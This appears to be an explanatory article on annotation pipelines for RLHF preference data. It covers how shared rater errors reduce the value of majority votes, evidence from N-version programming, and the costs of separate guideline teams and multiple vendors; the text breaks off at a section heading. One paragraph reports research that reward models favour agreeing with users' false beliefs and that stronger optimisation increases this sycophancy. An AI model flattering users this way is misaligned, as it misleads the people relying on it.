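# Annotation Pipelines Designed to Reduce Shared Rater Errors, and Their Costs

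## Why independent errors matter when several people rate the same item

An annotation pipeline is the series of steps by which people label data: writing a guideline (the labelling instructions), recruiting and training raters, labelling the items, and combining and checking the labels. AI developers use the labels to train and test models. Because any single rater makes mistakes, many pipelines collect several labels per item and combine them by majority vote or averaging. This cancels much of the error that raters make independently but little of the error they share, so a few pipeline designs are meant to make raters' mistakes less alike.

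In a typical task, a rater reads a user's request and two replies from a language model, then records which reply is better and often by how much. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which reply people would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes how a developer and a vendor (a company that recruits and manages raters) first agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000.

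NVIDIA is one of the few developers to have published how it collects such data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores closest together, dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them.

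Suppose five raters compare two answers to a user who asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. The first answer is short and correct. The second is longer, neatly laid out and wrong by a week. If one rater is tired and clicks the wrong button, that is an individual error, a mistake one rater makes for reasons the others do not share, and the other four outvote it. But suppose raters are instructed to reward thorough answers, with no mention of checking facts. Four of them prefer the long answer, with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the fifth, who knows about rice, gives −2. This is a shared error, in which several raters make the same mistake on the same item because of a common cause. The NVIDIA team's rule would keep the three 2s and discard the correct rater's −2.

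Shared error differs from systematic error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which random errors push labels in no consistent direction and systematic errors push them in a predictable one. A rater who always favours bullet points errs systematically, but if no other rater on the task has that habit, the error is individual and pooling the ratings dilutes it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater and the rater's momentary slips. Tendencies and slips stay individual unless something gives several raters the same tendency or makes them slip in the same way.

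### The arithmetic of correlated raters

Let each of n raters give a score whose error has variance σ², and let ρ be the error correlation between any two of them. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the raters always err together. It can also be negative, when one rater tends to be right where the other is wrong. The variance of the sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

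Var(mean) = σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

With ρ = 0 this is the familiar σ²/n. With ρ above 0 the average is less precise, and a natural way to express the loss is to ask how many independent raters would have done as well. Setting the expression equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives the effective number of raters:

effective number = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) states the general idea for any set of dependent sources, and survey statisticians use the same correction for clustered samples. Five raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent raters (5/1.4). At ρ = 0.3, they are equivalent to about 2.3 (5/2.2).

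| Raters per item | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

The bottom row follows from dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by n, which gives 1/[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so for any positive ρ the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. A developer can raise this limit by lowering the correlation, but not by hiring more people from the same pool. Five raters at ρ = 0.1 therefore give a higher effective number than any group of raters at ρ = 0.3, however large.

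The formula covers only scatter. A bias of the same size and direction on every item, such as a preference for whichever answer comes second, shifts the average without raising ρ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point about preference labels in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, where they write that a bias most raters share survives averaging even when the raters are independent, and that correlation also reduces precision. A bias towards longer answers does raise ρ, because it misleads raters only on items where the longer answer is worse, so they make errors on the same items.

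Many labels are simply right or wrong. If each rater is wrong on a share p of the items, the chance that two of them are wrong on the same item is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1−p)

If two raters each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1−p). The first term is the probability that both would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance of their errors, since p(1−p) is the variance of a right-or-wrong error. For p = 0.2, independent raters are both wrong on 4% of items. Raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are both wrong on 8.8% (0.04 + 0.048), more than twice as many. If one of these raters is wrong, the probability that the other is also wrong is 0.44 instead of 0.2.

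Correlated errors can severely reduce the benefit of a majority vote. If five raters are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8% of items. When errors are correlated, the majority's error rate depends on more than the pairwise correlation, but in a standard model where the raters' error rate varies from item to item according to a beta distribution, a correlation of ρ = 0.3 raises it to about 15%. Using five raters instead of one then takes five times the labour but only reduces the error rate from 20% to about 15%.

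### What measured correlations look like

The cleanest measurements come from AI judges, language models that rate items in place of people, because every judge can rate every item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about how one sentence bears on another, and counted a judge wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human raters. The mean error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli repeated the test with pairs of answers, a task close to the rice example, and found an effective number of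 2.0.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, doubling the ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

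People did better in Kohli's comparison, where ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This probably overstates how independent people's errors are. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the pooled answers of the same 100 people whose majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. The only correlation that could be measured was the clustering of errors on hard items.

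ρ is hard to measure because two raters who agree may both be right or both be wrong, and their labels alone do not show which. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) therefore defines error correlation relative to the true label. In practice, this requires reference labels that come from an expert or a verifiable answer and that should not depend on the causes that mislead the raters. The set need not be huge, since Kohli's estimates settled at around 200 items. Preference data poses a harder problem because some comparisons have no correct answer. When the choice between two replies is only a matter of taste, disagreement is not error and ρ has no meaning.

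More sophisticated ways of combining ratings recover little of the loss from shared errors, because giving a redundant rater less weight does not add the judgement an independent rater would have provided. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, argue that existing methods for combining crowd labels do not sufficiently model the correlations between workers, and they propose one that does. Kohli tried established methods on the AI panel, including one that weighted judges by their known accuracy, and the best stable result closed 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting.

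A reward model learns to predict raters' labels. Errors that differ between raters largely cancel out over many comparisons, but the model learns shared errors along with the other patterns in the labels. Optimising a language model hard against that reward then amplifies the shared errors. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found that reward models favoured agreeing with a user's false belief on 30–40% of test prompts, and that stronger selection for reward on those prompts produced more agreement.

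### Common causes and the designs aimed at them

Raters who never interact can still make correlated errors. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann call it a tempting mistake to assume that separation makes voters independent. Separated voters may still have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room, and the resulting correlations are usually positive. Annotation pipelines have similar common causes of error, and each design below addresses a different part of the problem.

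| Common cause | How raters come to err together | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A gap or slant in the guideline misleads everyone who follows it | Separate teams, each with its own guideline |
| Workforce and training | Raters from one labour pool, with the same trainers, bring the same habits | Several vendors |
| Drafts | Raters who see the same proposed label accept the same mistake | Blind labelling, with no model's draft in view |
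| Pressure to conform | Raters pick the answer they expect others to pick | Raters whose assignment is to find fault |
| Any cause still in place | The finished labels look consistent and are wrong | Expert audit of a sample |

Unlike the other four designs, the audit finds shared errors after they occur rather than removing a cause of them. It also supplies the reference labels needed to measure ρ.

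The evidence for these causes is uneven, but it is fairly direct for instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 language-understanding datasets for which crowd workers had written questions after reading a few examples. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the questions the workers wrote. Across all 14, the dominant pattern in the examples recurred in about 61% of the collected items. When the researchers removed the examples from the instructions for two of the datasets, the pattern became much rarer, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. These workers were writing text rather than judging it, so the percentages do not transfer to preference labels, though the mechanism plausibly does. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding*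 (2025), which concerns labelling more directly, attributes error rates above 20% to defective guidelines more than to careless raters, and cites a dataset with 23.7% of its labels wrong for that reason.

The evidence that shared workforce and training lead to shared errors is weaker. In the NVIDIA data, raters from one vendor tended to give clear verdicts and raters from the other hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suspect the first vendor's training was the cause, but the two vendors also worked on different kinds of prompt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions could shift a whole workforce's preferences in one direction, and they describe how to test this but report no measurements. AI judges offer a loose analogy, with mixed results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product labels for online shops, error correlation was 0.53 between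 judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a gap of only 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs in that panel were all between judges from different companies, so using different suppliers does not guarantee independent errors.

Suggested labels measurably influence raters. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) showed crowd raters a language model's suggested labels on a subjective text-labelling task, and the overlap between the crowd's labels and the model's rose by 40% or more at the usual threshold for a crowd decision. More overlap doesn't necessarily mean more error, since the suggestions may be correct. But a wrong suggestion gives every rater who sees it the same reason to be wrong.

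Quality control can itself create pressure to conform. A rule that discards the scores furthest from the rest, like the one in the NVIDIA pipeline, gives raters who know about it some reason to guess what their colleagues will choose. Under such a rule, the rater in the rice example who knew the right answer would learn not to give it.

All of these designs share three drawbacks, to different degrees. Teams or vendors that work from different rules may label similar items differently, which gives a model trained on their combined labels conflicting signals. Throughput, the number of finished labels per hour or per dollar, falls when raters start from scratch or when an expert repeats their work. Agreement scores, such as percent agreement or Cohen's kappa (which discounts the agreement expected by chance), may also fall, because some of the agreement they measure consists of shared mistakes.

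## Separate teams that write their own guidelines

Having several teams write their own guidelines and train their own raters, with no contact between teams, can limit the damage from a gap in any one guideline. Few studies have tested this design directly on preference data. Most of the theory and the best measurements come from research on N-version programming in software engineering. Since the 1970s, researchers in that field have asked separate teams to write the same program and then compared how the programs fail.

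### How the design works

The developer first writes a short statement of what the labels should measure and gives it to every team. For comparisons between two answers, the developer might ask raters to choose the answer that would leave the user better off, and to treat a false claim as a fault however well the answer reads. The developer leaves the procedure to each team, which decides whether raters score answers one at a time or side by side, which criteria they check first, when they should look something up and which examples they see in training.

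The teams then write their guidelines and train their raters in isolation. Most items can go to only one team, but a random subset goes to all of them, because the developer needs shared items to tell whether the teams label alike. If some of the shared items also have reference labels, the developer can measure how correlated the teams' errors are, as well as how often the teams disagree.

The final step is to combine the labels. With two teams, the simplest rule is to accept a label when both teams give it and send every other item to an adjudicator, a third person who decides. If only two labels are possible, a wrong label is accepted without adjudication only when raters from both teams are wrong on the same item.

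In the earlier example about cooked rice, a team whose guideline rewards thoroughness would choose the long, wrong answer, while a team whose guideline requires raters to look up any claim the user might act on would choose the short, correct one. This works even if neither team is better overall, because the disagreement alone is enough to send the item to someone who can check it.

### Why separation alone is not enough

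Isolated teams can still make the same mistakes, because some items are hard for everybody. Let θ(x) be the chance that a rater is wrong on item x, averaged over all the guidelines and raters that one way of working might produce. On any particular item, raters from two isolated teams err independently, so both are wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all items gives

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = p² + Var θ

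where p is the average error rate and Var θ is the variance of θ from item to item. Eckhardt and Lee derived this in 1985 for computer programs, with inputs in place of items. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), one failure is evidence that the input was a hard one, which makes a second failure more likely. Setting the expression equal to the earlier formula, p² + ρp(1−p), gives ρ = Var θ / [p(1−p)]. The error correlation between isolated teams that work the same way is therefore zero only if every item is equally hard.

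The effect is large when errors concentrate on a few items. Littlewood and colleagues give a made-up example with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A single program fails on 0.58% of uses. If two separately written programs failed independently, they would fail together on 0.0034% of uses. In the example they fail together on 0.37%, more than a hundred times as often.

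The way out is to make the teams work differently, so that items that are hard for one team are easier for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each method have its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB. The chance that a rater from each team is wrong on the same item becomes

P(both wrong) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

A variance cannot be negative but a covariance can, so two teams with different methods can in principle do better than independence.

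Suppose half the items are pairs of long answers and half are pairs of short ones. Guideline A clearly explains what a short answer must include but has little on checking facts, so its raters are wrong on 30% of the long pairs and 10% of the short ones. Guideline B has the opposite weakness, and its raters are wrong on 10% of the long pairs and 30% of the short ones. Raters using either guideline are wrong on 20% of items overall.

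| Pair of raters | Both wrong on long pairs | Both wrong on short pairs | Both wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two A raters | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| An A rater and a B rater | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Independent errors, 20% each | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The error correlation is about 0.06 between two A raters and −0.06 between an A rater and a B rater. The mixed pair requires some extra adjudication because it disagrees on 34% of items, compared with 30% for the two A raters.

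With the same numbers, isolating the teams achieves half the reduction in shared errors that deliberately making their guidelines differ would. Suppose each team is equally likely to write guideline A or guideline B. If one team writes the guideline for everyone, two raters are both wrong on 5% of items with either guideline. If two isolated teams each write one, they write the same guideline half the time, so the expected rate is 4%, the average of 5% and 3%. If the developer has one team write A and the other write B, the rate is 3%.

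Salako and Strigini (2013) prove in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that isolating teams that work in the same way never raises the average chance of a joint failure, provided that isolation replaces one shared influence with two independent draws from the same distribution and changes nothing else about the teams. But isolation doesn't help with items that are hard under every guideline a team might plausibly write. The isolated teams in the example get down to the 4% of independent raters only because the example has no such items.

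Different guidelines do not always help, because the second set may be worse. If B's raters were wrong on 20% of the long pairs and 50% of the short ones, an A rater and a B rater would both be wrong on 5.5% of items. That is lower than the 7% expected under independence but higher than the 5% for two A raters. Littlewood and Miller proved that mixing the methods cannot do worse than using either one alone if two A raters are both wrong as often as two B raters. Salako and Strigini extended the proof to teams that share some influences. For isolated teams, the result follows because (θA − θB)² is never negative, so the average of θA·θB is at most halfway between the averages of θA² and θB².

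Developers seldom know beforehand which guideline will be better. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) examined worst cases under this kind of uncertainty and concluded that requiring teams to use different methods is a more robust policy than only keeping them apart.

With majority voting, giving raters different guidelines can cause more errors than giving them all the same one. Suppose there are ten equally common types of item and three guidelines, each of which misleads its raters on two types and works perfectly on the rest. If all three raters follow the same guideline, the majority is wrong on 20% of items. If each follows a different guideline, with gaps at types 1 and 2 for A, 2 and 3 for B, and 1 and 3 for C, any given pair of raters is wrong together on only 10% of items. But types 1, 2 and 3 each mislead two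 of the three raters, so the majority is wrong on 30% of items. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen with programs. Sending every disagreement to an adjudicator avoids the problem, because no type misleads all three raters.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification of how to use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. All 27 eventually passed a 200-case acceptance test, and Knight and Leveson ran each on one million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But several programs failed on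 the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Popov and colleagues recalculated the joint failures for pairs with one program from each university and found that both programs failed on 0.0011% of inputs. This is 30 times the rate expected if failures were independent, but only 1/64 of the average failure rate of a single program. The data therefore support both pessimistic and optimistic views of N-version programming, and Popov and colleagues caution against using either ratio to predict the results of another project.

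The ratios carry over to annotation even less well. When errors are very rare, a weak correlation is enough to make joint errors many times more likely than they would be by chance. The published failure rates imply an error correlation of only about 0.02 between programs from the two universities. With the same correlation, two raters who are each wrong on 20% of items would both be wrong on 4.3% of them, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The experiment does establish that people who have never met, working 3,000 miles apart, make errors on the same inputs.

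The result started a long dispute. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. The critics objected that students had written the programs casually, that nobody had tested them enough and that the problem was too small. They conjectured that a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that no controlled experiment had shown that a stricter process reduces correlated failures. They also cited a NASA-led group that had tested 20 more programs, written with a process close to the one the critics favoured, and had again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

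The critics objected that the experiment's specification was only six pages long, while UCLA's ran to 64. Knight and Leveson had deliberately kept theirs short so that it described what the program should do, not how. UCLA's specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, and the UCLA team admitted that part of it was overspecified. Long shared guidelines would have the same effect on annotation teams, who would label consistently because they were all following the same procedure. But the short specification did not prevent correlated failures. According to Knight and Leveson, every such failure involved programs from both universities, and many came from faults that looked unrelated.

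Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests why the launch problem may exaggerate the dependence. The program joins many conditions with a logical OR, so an error in one condition becomes visible only when all the others are false. The same inputs make the others false in every program, so independent errors show up together. Comparisons of answers plausibly have a milder version of this problem. Misjudging one fault doesn't change the result if another fault already settles which answer is better, so raters' mistakes will surface together on close comparisons.

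Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake occurred in several agent systems and all three languages. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

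Voting in that experiment mostly corrected individual errors. Majority votes among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of the drop came from outvoting a single program that had failed 10,469 times. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, exactly the number on which at least two programs failed together within each language.

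### Trials with different specifications

All those programmers worked from a single document, like raters who share one guideline. Only a few trials gave teams different documents. The first NASA experiment, from 1983, used three specifications for 18 programs, one in English and two in more formal notations. Knight and Leveson list its failure rates as 27% for single programs and 20% for groups of three. If programs failed independently at the 27% rate, a majority of three would fail about 18% of the time, so the dependence looks modest. However, the test used only 100 inputs, perhaps chosen for their difficulty, and nobody tested for independence.

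In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The three programs were based on two specifications. Bishop reports that all the faults the researchers found by comparing the finished programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five faults appeared in only one program, because the teams had filled the gaps differently, and two appeared in two programs. An annotation developer could hope for roughly the same result. Because the teams interpreted the requirements separately, most gaps led to individual errors, which a comparison can catch, but anything missing from the requirements they shared could still cause a shared error.

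A follow-up to PODS shows how negative correlation can arise. The researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures on the same input. Some pairs coincided far more often than chance would predict. Others never coincided, because one program's fault always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two programs could not both be wrong. A narrow guideline and a broad one could work the same way for yes-or-no labels. If raters with a narrow definition of harm err only by missing harmful answers, and raters with a broad definition err only by flagging harmless ones, the two groups are never wrong on the same item, and every error appears as a disagreement.

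Bishop nevertheless doubted that different specifications should be used routinely, because they might not be equivalent. He advised writing one good specification unless someone could prove mathematically that several meant the same. Nobody can prove this for annotation guidelines, so this is a serious objection to the whole design. But a single good specification is hard to get, and ordinary checking does little to improve it. In an experiment with three reactor programs, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, specification faults made up 10 of the 18 that remained. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own faults but hardly any that came from the specification. Quality control that compares raters with one another is probably also better at catching individual raters' mistakes than errors in their shared guidelines.

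### How labels move when the instructions change

Several studies show that changing annotation instructions changes the labels raters assign. They provide less evidence on whether it also changes which items raters get wrong, because most of them lack reference labels.

Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, asked 1,013 people in the United States to mark which of 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage contained an argument. Each person followed one of four guidelines adapted from earlier research. The researchers recruited equal groups of liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each sentence received 16 labels, one for each combination of guideline and group. The strictest guideline, which required evidence for a claim, produced the fewest positive labels.

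The choice of guideline also changed how much the groups differed. The rate of positive labels differed significantly by politics or gender under three of the guidelines, but not under the least demanding one. Under those three, conservative men marked the most sentences as arguments. The complexity of the guidelines did not explain the pattern. A guideline can therefore bias one group of annotators when another guideline would not, and the resulting differences between groups are hard to predict from reading the guideline.

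Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also trained a model on about 17,000 sentences that other researchers had labelled under one of the four definitions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of arguments it finds with the share of its finds that are correct, was about 0.70 against new labels made under the same definition and about 0.59 against labels made under the strictest one. Much of that gap comes from the definitions rather than from rater mistakes, because a claim without evidence counts as an argument under one guideline but not under another.

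The clearest case of instructions causing errors is still Parmar and colleagues' finding that crowd workers copy patterns from the examples in their instructions. Separate teams would at least choose different examples, so any copying would differ between teams. More recently, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) attributed systematic misreadings to passages in the guideline that remained ambiguous. The study did not vary the guideline, however, so this explanation is an untested inference.

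Changing the task format also changes the labels, with or without a new guideline. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) compares two ways of asking people how two pieces of text relate when no word such as "because" makes the link explicit. Each format was better at identifying certain relations, a complementary pattern that is beneficial under Littlewood and Miller's model, and models benefited from training on labels from both. But the formats also produced systematically different labels, since a model trained on one format did worse on labels from the other than on texts about new subjects.

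Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran the closest experiment on preference data. They had 33 graduate students label 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset in two formats. In one, students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and in the other, they chose the better of two answers and said how much better it was. The same two students labelled each item in both formats. Agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more) of 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but the students disagreed on different items. The size of their disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other, and the most contested items overlapped by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

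Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. If errors behaved like disagreements, the errors of two teams with different formats would have a low covariance, and the teams would seldom be wrong together. But two raters give a very noisy measure of an item's difficulty, and labelling twice in the same format might also have produced a low overlap. The experiment included no such repeat. Between 10% and 13% of items were highly contested in each format, so chance alone would give an overlap of roughly 0.1. The overlap of 0.25 therefore suggests that some items are hard in both formats. Pooling the two sets of labels did not raise overall agreement, which stayed at about 0.45. Without reference labels, it is impossible to tell which of the students' labels were errors.

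### Costs, clarifications and drift

Two teams need two guidelines, two pilots and two training programmes. Littlewood and colleagues note that in software, coding costs multiply with the number of versions, while other costs grow more slowly. The software teams share one set of requirements, though it needs more careful drafting, and comparing their programs can make testing cheaper. Comparison also helps in annotation, because disagreements between teams are a cheap way to find gaps in both guidelines.

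How much a developer learns from a comparison depends on how it handles the disagreements. Bishop describes a rerun of PODS in which every discrepancy between programs prompted an analysis of all the programs, which found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments counted a fault as found only when a majority outvoted the faulty program, and they found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop suggests that the procedure explains part of the difference, since a vote hides every case in which two wrong programs outvote a correct one. For items that all teams label, it is therefore worth investigating each disagreement before counting votes.

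Isolation has a cost of its own, because teams have questions. In one NASA experiment each team asked an average of 150, and in a later flight-control experiment 11. The usual practice was to send corrections to everybody, which creates a new common influence. Salako and Strigini add a term for such influences:

P(both wrong) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB) + E[Cov(θA, θB given the item)]

The last covariance is computed across the forms the shared influence might have taken, such as a well-judged or a misleading clarification. It is positive when the same clarification tends to help or hurt both teams on the same items. Suppose one annotation team asks whether to penalise an answer for being too long, and the coordinator tells everyone to ignore length. This may correct an error both teams were making, which would lower pA and pB. It may also make both teams overlook padding. Salako and Strigini have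 no general rule for which effect is larger.

The software trials give some support to sharing corrections. Bishop reports that in a UCLA experiment that sent corrections to all teams, only two of 93 faults were common faults from the specification, and that a successor experiment found no specification faults after acceptance testing. But Knight and Leveson's objection applies to the UCLA result, because the programs were so similar in design that a low count of identical faults is weak evidence of how often they would fail together. For annotation, a reasonable compromise would be to send every team any correction to the common statement, since they already share it, and to answer questions about procedure privately.

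Some developers may decide that isolating teams has too many drawbacks, even if it reduces shared errors. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. People who write annotation guidelines similarly need to talk to the researchers who will use the labels.

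The larger risk is that the guidelines gradually drift until they measure different things. A disagreement between teams is then no longer evidence of an error, and the adjudicator can only decide which guideline to prefer. The common statement should limit this drift, because the teams share a definition of a good answer and differ only in how they look for one.

Knight and Leveson's experiment supports this reply for programs. Their short specification left the method open, and 27 programs still computed the same thing on more than 99.9% of inputs, on average. But a specification can define a program's correct output exactly, and an acceptance test can reject programs that don't meet it, whereas "better for the user" can't be defined that precisely.

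The evidence from annotation is less encouraging. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked their students to judge "quality" and deliberately didn't explain the word. When the same student judged the same item in both formats, the two preferences matched 60% of the time. Two different students using one format matched 54% to 59% of the time, so switching formats changed labels about as much as switching people did. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, but it suggests that sharing a single undefined word is not enough to make two procedures agree. A shared page might be enough, but none of these experiments varied the common statement while leaving the teams to write their own procedures.

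A developer could run a pilot to find out whether a second team reduces shared errors. Two raters from each team would label the same items, chosen because their answers can be verified. If raters from different teams are both wrong on an item less often than raters from the same team, the guidelines have different gaps and the second team is helping. To check separately for drift, adjudicators who have seen only the common statement would try to settle the teams' disagreements on ordinary items. If they often can't tell which team is right, the statement is too vague. The pilot would have to be fairly large, since distinguishing a joint error rate of 5% from one of 3% with conventional confidence takes more than a thousand items.

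## Hiring several annotation vendors

When a developer hires several vendors, each vendor recruits and trains its own raters, sets their pay and checks their work before delivery. The developer usually still gives them all the same guideline and items, and often the same labelling software. Extra vendors can therefore reduce shared errors only where those errors come from recruitment, training or management rather than from the developer's guideline.

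Clients also shape how vendors' raters are trained. *SAM 3* (2025), which documents a Meta model that outlines objects in images, reports that the vendor set the hourly wage and Meta provided the software. Meta's researchers checked the work of the vendor's raters and quality team, and met the vendor weekly to settle ambiguities. They also answered its questions in a shared spreadsheet and kept adding new cases to the guidelines. This reduced repeat errors. But a developer that did the same with several vendors would give them all the same training, including any mistakes in its own answers.

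### Splitting items or overlapping vendors

A developer can send each item to a single vendor or have raters from several vendors label the same item. Only the second arrangement allows one vendor's raters to contradict or outvote another's.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and two vendors, and wants six raters to judge each comparison. Vendor A has trained its raters to reward long answers. If the developer splits the comparisons evenly between the vendors, all six raters on each of A's 5,000 comparisons have that habit, with no raters from vendor B to disagree. If three raters from each vendor judge every comparison, the habit shows up as a disagreement between vendors, which an adjudicator can settle. Both arrangements use 60,000 labels, so having both vendors judge every item adds no labelling for a developer that already collects several labels per item, but it doubles the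 labelling for one that collects a single label.

Splitting still helps training somewhat. A's habit appears in only half of the reward model's training data, so the model should learn a weaker version of it. But the labels in A's half are no better than before, and splitting doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

The formula for the effective number of raters extends easily to several vendors. Let ρw be the error correlation between two raters within one vendor, and ρb the correlation between raters from different vendors. If an item has n raters, m from each vendor, every rater has m−1 colleagues and n−m outsiders on that item, so

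effective number = n / [1 + (m−1)ρw + (n−m)ρb]

With six raters per item and ρw = 0.3, the results are:

| Source of the six raters | ρb = 0.1 | ρb = 0.2 | ρb = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Two vendors, three raters each | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Three vendors, two raters each | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The gain depends on the gap between ρw and ρb, and there appears to be no public measurement of it for annotation vendors. If the gap were 0.05, like the one between model families in Kohli's panel of AI judges, a second vendor would raise the effective number from 2.4 to just under 2.6.

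### Measuring a vendor effect

A vendor effect is a difference in labels caused by which vendor supplied the raters. Comparing vendors' batches is a poor way to measure it, because the batches may differ in difficulty. If raters at both vendors are wrong on 10% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, but 80% of vendor A's items are hard and only 20% of vendor B's are, A's raters will be wrong on 26% of their items and B's on 14%, though the vendors are equally good. A could even be the better vendor and still look worse. The difference in hedging between NVIDIA's two vendors is hard to interpret for this reason, since they worked on different kinds of prompt.

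Random assignment solves this problem. To measure error correlation, the developer also needs an overlap set, a random sample of items that every vendor labels. At least two raters from each vendor should label each of these items, because the developer can't estimate ρw from a single rater per vendor. The items should look like ordinary work, or a vendor might give them to its best raters. Some of the items need reference labels from someone with no connection to the vendors.

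The developer can then separate three sources of error in the scores. After removing each vendor's average error, write a rater's remaining error on an item as

error = item + (vendor × item) + rater

The item term is the error that everyone tends to make on that item. The vendor × item term is the extra error that one vendor's raters share on it, and the last term is the individual rater's own error. Raters from the same vendor share the first two terms, but raters from different vendors share only the item term, so the gap ρw − ρb is the share of the error variance that comes from the vendor × item term. If the gap is close to zero, raters from a second vendor add hardly any more independence than extra raters from the first.

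Detecting small gaps takes many items. When the true correlation is near zero, an estimate from one pair of raters has a standard error of about 0.07 with 200 items and 0.03 with 1,000. Averaging over many pairs helps, but 200 items would probably be too few to detect a gap of 0.05.

### Firms that labelled the same material

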